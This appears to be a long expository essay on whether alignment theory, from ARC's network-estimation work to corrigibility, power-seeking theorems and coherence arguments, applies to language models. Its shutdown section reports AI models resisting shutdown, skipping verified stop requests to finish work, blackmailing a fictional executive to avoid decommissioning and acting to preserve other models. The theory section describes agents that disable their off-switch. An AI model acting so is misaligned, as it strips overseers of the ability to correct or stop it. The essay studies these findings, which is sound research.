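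The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, a short statistical description of the activity inside the network, without ever running it. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the distribution of its activity is close to a bell curve. The description therefore begins with means and covariances, then adds higher-order cumulants, which measure the departure from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, their best version needs time proportional to n/ε² for a network n units wide, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments with ReLU agree with it.

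At a width of 256, the algorithm was around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four, measured in arithmetic operations. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error under 30%. Sampling does worse than guessing zero for such probabilities. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not tried to optimise the code.

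With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling at this width. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have since set up a public contest to find methods that still work in deeper random networks. ARC does not know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow.

The more important gap is that no one uses random networks in practice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since all networks start out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly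 less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

ARC has made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer where only the final weights are trained, but it admits that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure. Part of its plan is to notice when a network gets a good score for the wrong reasons, and nobody has managed to state that part as a mathematical conjecture. For now, the theorem's assumptions hold exactly for a class of networks that people can build and test, which is more than most work in agent foundations achieves, but that class does not include any trained model.

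### Resolution

Resolution, the new nonprofit originally called Sequent, wants to pursue several such theories at once. Its leader is Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and its founders include Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution does not think any one of its approaches is highly likely to succeed, but it hopes at least one will.

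Eight independent approaches with a 10% chance of success each would have about a 57% chance of producing at least one success. But alignment approaches are not independent, because most of them assume that advanced AI will be a trained network, or at least something trained, and those could all fail together if that is wrong. Pursuing several approaches therefore protects much better against one theory failing than against a shared assumption being wrong.

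Resolution gives two main reasons for combining theory and experiment. The first is that theory and experiment catch different mistakes, so a false idea that survives one may fail the other. Resolution's theorems will describe simplified systems, so experiments can add confidence even when a proof has been formally checked. The second is that different theories can fill each other's gaps. Singular learning theory might show when during training an intervention would have the most effect, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on supervising AI could supply that aim. A training method such as debate is useless if it has safe outcomes that training never reaches, and a theory of learning might establish whether training reaches them.

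Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, then granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million was given at once and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The money is partly for people and partly for running AI models, because Resolution expects AI to do much of the research.

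### When proofs become cheap

AI now regularly proves and refutes hard conjectures. Fortune (2026) reported that AI had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that an OpenAI model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a few months after another had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from OpenAI, which came with a computer-checkable version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard.

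Theoretical alignment has always been short of people, so proofs that take little human work ought to help it. They help most where researchers can already state exactly what they want. For example, ARC can ask for an estimator for a particular architecture that beats sampling, and anyone can check a candidate by proof or by experiment. Researchers cannot yet state the question of what a goal is precisely enough for a theorem prover to work on it.

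Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers here. ARC's own conjecture is a good example. Its first version concerned circuits that always output 1. ARC noticed that in some natural families nearly all random circuits have a constant output, so the supposed coincidence is not surprising. Even with a better family, a checker could succeed by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. An AI might have quickly found a correct proof of a repaired version of that conjecture, but the proof would have been worthless. ARC changed the property, found that one of the problems remained, and only then moved to reversible circuits.

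Quick proofs can still speed up this process, because a theorist who can get a hundred consequences of a definition overnight will find the absurd ones sooner. AI may also become good at choosing definitions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new construction, so these systems do more than recombine known steps. But the AI knew from the conjecture what the construction had to achieve. Whether a definition of "goal" fits the inside of a trained network depends partly on the network, so a proof cannot settle it without measurements.

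ARC suspects that its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. In that case an AI could never prove it, though it might find a checker that seems to work. If the conjecture is false, an AI might refute it. ARC says it would like to know, because it might then abandon the idea that networks are explainable in its sense.

### Repeating language-model research on other systems

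According to a 2026 argument, much current alignment research would still be useful if the first dangerous AI were not a language model, because people could repeat the research on the new system. Such an AI might learn mainly by writing to a memory, depend on a separate system of symbolic rules, or learn to act before it learns about the world. The argument assumes that the AI is at least as capable as current models but not vastly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do particular things. This conflicts with the usual argument for theory, which is that experiments on today's language models will be worthless if the first dangerous AI is something else.

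| Method | What it needs from the new system | Likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities or scheming | Inputs and outputs | Yes, with little change |
| Training in a hidden goal to see whether auditors find it | A way to train it | Mostly |
| Splitting internal activity into sparse parts | Few parts active at any one time | Probably |
| Steering behaviour by altering internal activity | A direction in the activity that controls the behaviour | Perhaps, but with no strong reason to expect it |
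| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning written out in words | No, if the reasoning is not visible |

Sparse methods may carry over to other architectures because a general AI of any design needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task. They would work better if different systems learn similar concepts, since researchers could then translate an unfamiliar system's activity into that of a language model they already understand. Reading chains of thought is the method that most clearly depends on one kind of system. Developers can monitor the reasoning of current models because the models write much of it down, but a model that reasoned entirely in its internal activity would produce no written reasoning to monitor.

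Language models might also help directly, because developers who trust them could use them to monitor the new system or rerun the old experiments on it. That would shorten the delay after a change of architecture, but it would not help if the language models were misaligned.

The main weakness of the argument is that an experiment repeated on a different kind of AI may not measure the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about how another kind of AI behaves. Researchers who deliberately train a bad habit into a model already have to ask whether it resembles one that would arise by itself, and they would have to ask again for the new system. If the new system generalised from its training differently, it could get reassuring scores on familiar tests for the wrong reasons.

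A theory could have an advantage here if it stated the conditions under which a test is informative and researchers could check those conditions in the new system. Current theories mostly cannot do this, and in some respects they are less portable than the experiments. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs because a recurrent network uses the same weights repeatedly, and it also lists transformers as an open problem. ARC would need new mathematics to handle a recurrent network, whereas a team could rerun a behavioural test on one within days.

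Researchers could therefore measure whether theory is more robust than empirical testing. After a change of architecture, they could record how long each method takes to work again and how well its results predict the new system's behaviour in untested situations. A theorem would deserve its reputation for generality if its predictions held up better than those of a rerun test.

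## What became of agent foundations when language models arrived

Agent foundations has already been through one large change in how people build AI. When MIRI made the subject its main focus in 2013, theorists usually modelled an advanced AI as a rational agent whose programmers would write down its goals. Language models are instead neural networks trained on human text. Their design, training method, data and objective all differed from what the theorists had pictured, so their arrival tested the early results harder than a switch from one kind of network to another would have.

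### Separable goals and short decision rules

Critics say that the early work made three assumptions about advanced AI:

1. Its decision process is separate from its model of the world, so someone could disconnect it and attach it to a different model.
2. The decision process is much shorter than the world model, and people can understand it.
3. As the AI becomes more capable, its decision process approaches an ideal that people can also write down.

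In AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfect agent, one formula picks the action with the highest expected reward, and a separate mixture of every possible program makes the predictions. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights hold its knowledge of Paris and whatever makes it choose one action over another. It also learned concepts such as "hypothesis" and "cause" from data, just as it learned about Paris. Critics add that larger models make decisions in more complicated ways than smaller ones.

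Goals and knowledge remain separable in a weak sense, since a user can give a language model a new task in one sentence and the model will apply the same knowledge to it. But whatever determines whether the model follows that sentence is still somewhere in the weights, and nobody knows how to detach it. Researchers have not found a short decision rule inside a language model, though they have not shown that none exists.

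### Corrigibility and the correction term

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

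The agent in the model takes an action, observes whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It maximises expected utility. Let U_N be the utility function for its normal goal and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

Suppose an agent expects 8 units of utility from its normal work, and there is an even chance that someone will press its shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the button alone is worth 4 on average. Disabling it uses up 1 unit but leaves the agent with 7, so the agent disables it. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent presses the button itself. If shutting down is worth 8, the agent has no incentive to disable or press the button, but only until the utility it expects from its work changes.

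Soares and colleagues therefore examined a proposal by Stuart Armstrong called utility indifference, which recalculates the balance for every action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E is the agent's own expectation. The correction term f(a) is the utility the agent expects without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. A press and no press are then both worth E[U_N | no press, a], so the agent will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when it sees a press, because f(a) is already fixed by then and cannot affect its last choice.

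The first of the proposal's two failures is that it gives the agent no incentive to make sure shutdown works. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and leaving out the shutdown code would raise its normal utility from 8 to 8.01. If someone then pressed the shutdown button, the machines would keep running, and the agent's shutdown utility, U_S, would fall from 1 to −1,000. But the correction term would rise from 7 to 1,008.01, which cancels the loss completely, so the agent leaves out the code to gain 0.01.

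The agent also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 units of utility for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the correction term makes the plan worth 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. In a less trivial setting, the agent could do something destructive after every disappointment so that people press the button.

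*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanation of the paper, stresses that the results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no special ideas about agents. They therefore still hold for every such maximiser, whatever it runs on. But to use the correction term, a programmer has to compute the agent's expectations of U_N and U_S and then change the quantity it maximises. A trained network is a list of weights, with no explicit U_N among them for the programmer to use.

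A developer could instead put the correction into the training reward, by compensating the network whenever somebody interrupts it. The theorem would then apply only if training produced a network that maximises the corrected reward in every situation, including those absent from training, and the proof does not establish that it would. This would probably not have surprised Soares and colleagues, who thought it quite likely that the eventual framework for corrigibility would look nothing like theirs.

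Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has since proposed a solution to the shutdown problem that can be used in training. The agent should have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that it has no reason to give anything up to stay on longer. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Carissa Cullen and colleagues reward agents for choosing at random between the available lengths and for doing well within whichever length they get. In simple grid games, their trained agents did both almost perfectly.

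Thorstad objects to what the agent gives up. In one of the games, an agent has two moves, or five if it steps on a button first. The ideal agent chooses the short game half the time, however many more coins the long one offers. Safety may justify that loss, but the conditions of 2015 were supposed to avoid it. The evidence that the method works is also now experimental, because no theorem guarantees what a network will learn from the reward.

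### Experiments on shutdown

The shutdown problem doesn't depend on an agent having a utility function, and researchers have tested language models on it. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

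According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, reports a peak rate of 97% for the whole experiment of over 100,000 trials, and says that some of this resistance occurred despite explicit instructions.

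Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, argues that the wording of the instructions explains most of the failure to accept shutdown. In the original test, the user asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. In 1,000 runs of each version, Gemini complied 7% of the time with no advance warning and 84% when the user had told it to allow shutdown. It complied every time when the instructions said that shutdown came first, even if they added that a newer model would replace it, and every time when the shutdown came after the work was finished. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate for that exact wording is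 probably below 0.3%, though another wording could do worse, as Schlatter's clarified prompts did in the same test.

People on both sides largely agree that the models were trying to finish a task and did not value survival for its own sake. This brings the two explanations closer together, because in the theoretical argument, too, an agent resists shutdown so that it can achieve more of its goal. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post made this point and added that developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a capable AI might notice. A reply distinguished between a narrow tendency to protect the current task and a general tendency to stay running whatever the task. The experiments support the narrow tendency but give little evidence of the general one.

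In an Anthropic experiment, leading models worked for a fictional company that planned to decommission them. *The Law of Stop* reports that they blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Ambiguity is a poorer explanation here, because no ordinary reading of an office assistant's instructions calls for blackmail, although the scenario was just as artificial.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) made the tests more realistic in *ShutdownMod* by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of ordinary programming work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six wordings of the request, and gave each model a way to check a digital signature proving that the request came from its operator. Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the source of the recordings. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the check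 had confirmed the request. The models' stated reasons included wanting to finish nearly completed work. When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was almost gone and ordered to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and others that hid the request in a file the model read during its task. When the request is hidden, the right response is to continue the task. The table gives their results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

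| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

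Without the check, the models that stopped most reliably for their operator also tended to stop for anyone. This difficulty does not arise in the 2015 model, because its agent observes directly whether someone has pressed the button. A language model has to judge whether a message counts as pressing the button.

These tests cover only the first of the five conditions. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would still get a perfect score. The condition about other agents has had less attention, but Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested the models may be imitating human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, the behaviour comes from the training data, and a theory that derives resistance from an agent's own goal would not have predicted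 it.

### The power-seeking theorems

The claim that agents with almost any goal will avoid shutdown was informal until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of it. In environments with certain symmetries, the best course of action for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open. Real AI systems do not act optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition.

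Their example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so an agent that picks the best ending survives in twice as many cases as it dies.

Suppose a setting, such as a reward function, directs a decision process, and A and B are two sets of outcomes. The process is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and these rearrangements are all distinct, even across different settings. If k rearrangements of a setting favour A, then at least nk favour B. When B contains the outcomes that require staying alive or gaining power, most settings lead the agent towards them.

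The proof does not depend on what computes the decision. It covers an agent that maximises utility and one that picks an ending at random, but not a "stubborn" agent that always chooses death. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no reward can direct it elsewhere and the proof's condition fails. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword as well as a key. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, though they call this speculation.

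It is hard to establish whether a language model's training meets the condition, because a direct check would require training a large model repeatedly with rearranged rewards. An easier check is to treat the user's task as θ and test whether one trained model behaves differently when the task changes. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in nearly all of Biyani and colleagues' main tests, whatever its task. In choosing whether to stop, it behaves like the stubborn agent, so the theorem does not apply to that choice. Developers can apparently train retargetability away for a particular decision, which is roughly what corrigibility requires, but the tests do not show whether they have done so for other decisions.

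"Most settings" also refers to a count of rearrangements rather than a probability. Developers don't pick rewards at random from those rearrangements, just as real tasks aren't drawn evenly from all possible tasks. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later tried to derive a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad replies that networks generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if albino snakes never came up in training. This seems right, and singular learning theory also suggests that the odds are unequal, because some solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than others.

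Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that the theorems do not establish a strong enough claim to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the idea may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Turner himself, on his website TurnTrout, now calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, but thinks the retargetability result could apply to realistic agents.

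### Logical induction

People often have to judge a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI defined reasonable probabilities for a reasoner that needs time to think.

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that runs a kind of stock market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical sentence, and a share in the sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

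Suppose a fast program can list an endless series of true sentences, and the market keeps pricing them at 0.6. A trader could buy each one and gain 0.4 every time. A logical inductor's prices for such a series must therefore approach 1, even if finding the proofs takes far longer than listing the sentences. If no fast trader can find a pattern in a series, the prices approach the long-run fraction of its sentences that are true. For claims that certain extremely distant digits of π are 7, that fraction is 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion.

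The theorem refers only to prices, so in principle it does not depend on architecture. But all its guarantees concern the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Changing any finite number of a logical inductor's prices leaves it a logical inductor, so no finite record of bad guesses could show that a system fails the criterion. A language model with fixed weights and limited input does not run forever on ever longer sentences, so the criterion hardly applies to it.

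The algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and no working AI system uses it. Its influence has been on other theory. In 2023, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer adapted the approach to choosing between actions, and LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index lists a 2024 post that applies logical inductors to decision theory.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction dates from the 1960s, long before MIRI, but it supplies the predictions in AIXI and much of agent foundations builds on it. It gives a sequence x the weight

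M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. Short programs count for most. To predict the next symbol, one compares the weights of the possible continuations.

Solomonoff proved that if some program generates a sequence of bits, possibly with random choices, the expected squared errors of the predictor M add up to at most (ln 2)/2 times the length of the shortest such program. For a program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, even over an endless sequence, so nearly all the predictions must be nearly perfect. No computer can calculate M exactly, and the theorem does not cover how a network would approximate it.

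Cole Wyeth used this theory to predict, apparently correctly, how language models would do on the output of random programs. Wyeth reasoned that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights, approximates Solomonoff induction.

Peter Bloem tested the connection in the other direction in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). Bloem repeatedly passed random data through random computations and trained a model to predict the results before training it on any real data. The model could then predict several kinds of data without further training, and larger models did better. With further training on real data, including text, it learned faster and generalised better than a model without this pre-training.

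Both findings could have a more ordinary explanation. Random computations produce a lot of repetition, and a network that learns to spot and continue repeated patterns will do better on almost any sequence. A stronger test would check whether a model's total error grows in line with the length of the shortest program that generates the data, as the theorem requires of the ideal predictor. Researchers would have to use programs of known length, and even then the theory defines length only up to a constant that depends on the programming language.

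Of the four results, this one fits language models best, probably because their basic training is sequence prediction. It has fewer implications for safety than the others, though, because it covers only prediction.

### Did problems survive better than solutions?

The history of the shutdown button suggests that problem statements survive a change of architecture better than proposed solutions. Ten years later, researchers could still ask whether a language model would let people turn it off, but the model had nowhere to add the correction term. However, a problem can also survive simply because nobody has solved it, and a problem statement claims less than a solution does, so less of it can be wrong.

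This pattern has exceptions among both the problems and the solutions. The problem of combining U_N and U_S into one utility function lost most of its practical interest when AI arrived without utility functions. So did the problem of how an agent that acts only on proofs can trust its successor. Solomonoff's predictor is a solution that has produced a successful prediction about language models.

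A better dividing line is whether a result refers to a system's behaviour or to its internal parts. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem mentions only a button and the agent's actions. His proposed solution is also about behaviour, so Cullen and colleagues could train for it. Retargetability concerns how outcomes change with a setting, and Solomonoff's theory concerns predictions. The correction term requires a particular component that the new systems lack. Four results from one research tradition are too few to establish a rule. Referring only to behaviour is also not enough, because logical induction's criterion carried over in principle but is of no use in testing a model.

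### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI stopped supporting its Agent Foundations team in 2024, saying that alignment research was too slow, not that the team's work did not fit language models. In January, MIRI (2024) announced that it would put policy and public communication before research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them think that dangerous AI might need few further advances in algorithms. Most of its researchers answered a poll in late 2023, and their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away.

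MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Soares's 2020 statement that a research push had "largely failed" referred to a separate, engineering-heavy programme that began in 2017.

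Slow progress and poor transfer overlap, since a theory that needs years of extra work to fit current systems is slow partly for that reason. Still, the decision is evidence about MIRI's forecasts more than about the theorems. Not everyone at MIRI agreed. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a note to the January announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation. An employee, who is unlikely to be neutral, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* and said that its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

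A reader of the January announcement objected that only perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them starting from similar ideas, so their results were weak evidence that it could not be solved quickly. Some of those people continued the work elsewhere. Demski left MIRI and was looking for funding by August 2024. Researchers were still adding new work to the LessWrong index in February 2026.

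## Whether real systems meet the assumptions of decision theory

The results on the shutdown button cover only agents that maximise expected utility. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but there is a well-known argument that capable systems will come to maximise expected utility whatever their design. If they do, the shutdown results would become relevant again.

### The coherence argument

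Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent. The agent accepts each time and ends up with C again, three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. An agent that wastes resources like this should do worse than its rivals, so training or competition should favour agents with consistent preferences. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that he counts coherence theorems among "selection theorems", results about what kind of system selection pressure produces.

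The theorem that links consistent preferences to utility is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome some probability. Its four axioms are:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
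3. Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
4. Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does when the same chance of a third lottery N dilutes both.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives every outcome x a number such that

the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to x. Each sum is a lottery's expected utility.

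*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that an agent that breaks even one of the axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. The trader's trick shows that breaking transitivity can lose an agent money, but the argument needs the same to be true of every axiom, and completeness is a problem. Suppose an agent violates completeness because it cannot rank a bicycle against a holiday, with or without an extra $10. It might swap the holiday and the $10 for the bicycle, then the bicycle for the holiday alone, and lose $10. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. An agent that follows this rule cannot be drained of money this way, even though it has no utility function.

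Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem depends on gaps of this kind between courses of events of different lengths. The theorem doesn't apply to Wentworth's stock market for a different reason, which is that the market's preferences depend on its past trades.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection. The theorem does not restrict what counts as an outcome, so an outcome could be the entire history of what an agent observes and does. For any agent, we can define a utility function U(h) that is 1 if every action in the history h is one the agent might have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent's own behaviour always scores the maximum of 1. A robot that twitches at random therefore maximises expected utility, and so does the agent that keeps paying to go round in circles. If every possible behaviour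 maximises some utility function, a developer learns nothing about what an AI will do from knowing that it maximises one. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the objection is technically sound, but argues that Shah overlooks an important link between coherence and goals.

A restriction on what utility can depend on gives the theory content again. Suppose it depends only on what the agent owns, and that the agent always prefers more money to less. For each of the three trades to be an improvement, we would need

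u(C, −3¢) > u(A, −2¢) > u(B, −1¢) > u(C, 0¢).

The agent would then have to prefer owning C and having lost three cents to owning C and having lost nothing, which contradicts its preference for money. No utility function of the restricted kind fits this agent, so the theory now rules out some behaviour. Both parts of the restriction are necessary. An agent that was indifferent between all possessions would maximise its utility whatever it did.

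Neither part follows from the axioms. Both are assumptions about what a particular system cares about, and they need separate evidence, which training might provide. A developer who rewards an agent for working software and penalises wasted steps is selecting for behaviour that brings about certain outcomes efficiently. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that there is at least a pressure in this direction, which is a weaker claim than a theorem but a more plausible one.

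This defense of the argument still does not depend on architecture, since rewarding outcomes should have a similar effect on a transformer and a recurrent network. But the argument now depends on the training method and the objective. It is weak for a network trained only to predict text, because that training does not reward the network for the effects of its predictions.

### The preferences that language models state

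Researchers can test whether a system has a utility function if they fix the list of outcomes in advance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, and a utility function has to account for the choices between them with about one number per outcome, so most sets of arbitrary choices would not fit one.

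Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. They fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

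They also looked for cycles like the one the trader exploited. If a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. This held even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when valuing a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election.

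Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though this did not show that they actively resist such changes.

The most serious objection to the method is that a forced choice partly builds in the completeness it is supposed to test. A model with no preference between two outcomes must still pick one, and it may do so based on some superficial feature of the wording. Swapping the order of the options corrects for a tendency to answer "A", since a model that always does so counts as indifferent, but not for a tendency to choose the more familiar country or the larger number. Such tendencies could produce a very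 consistent ranking even if the model had no preferences about the outcomes themselves.

Consistent answers are also weaker evidence than consistent actions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance, but the fitted utilities leave many choices unexplained, and naming a painting is very different from pursuing a goal through hundreds of steps.

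### Whether their mistakes are consistent

A later study looked at what happens when models fail at tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "The Hot Mess of AI" defines "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 as its mistakes become less consistent. The paper argues that an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal would have mostly bias, while a "hot mess" AI would have mostly variance.

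The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks ranged from science questions to repairing software. The work dates from the summer of 2025, so these models are now old. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held within a single question. When Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half had much higher incoherence and almost the same accuracy.

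The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function step by step. As the transformers grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

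From all this Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the paper slides between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Their coding measure shows why this matters. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability p. Its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is

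p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A model that passes the test nine times out of ten has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that never passes has an incoherence of 0. But the second model may not know how to solve the problem, so its consistent failure isn't evidence of a consistent goal. The first model usually succeeds, so "incoherent" is a poor description of it.

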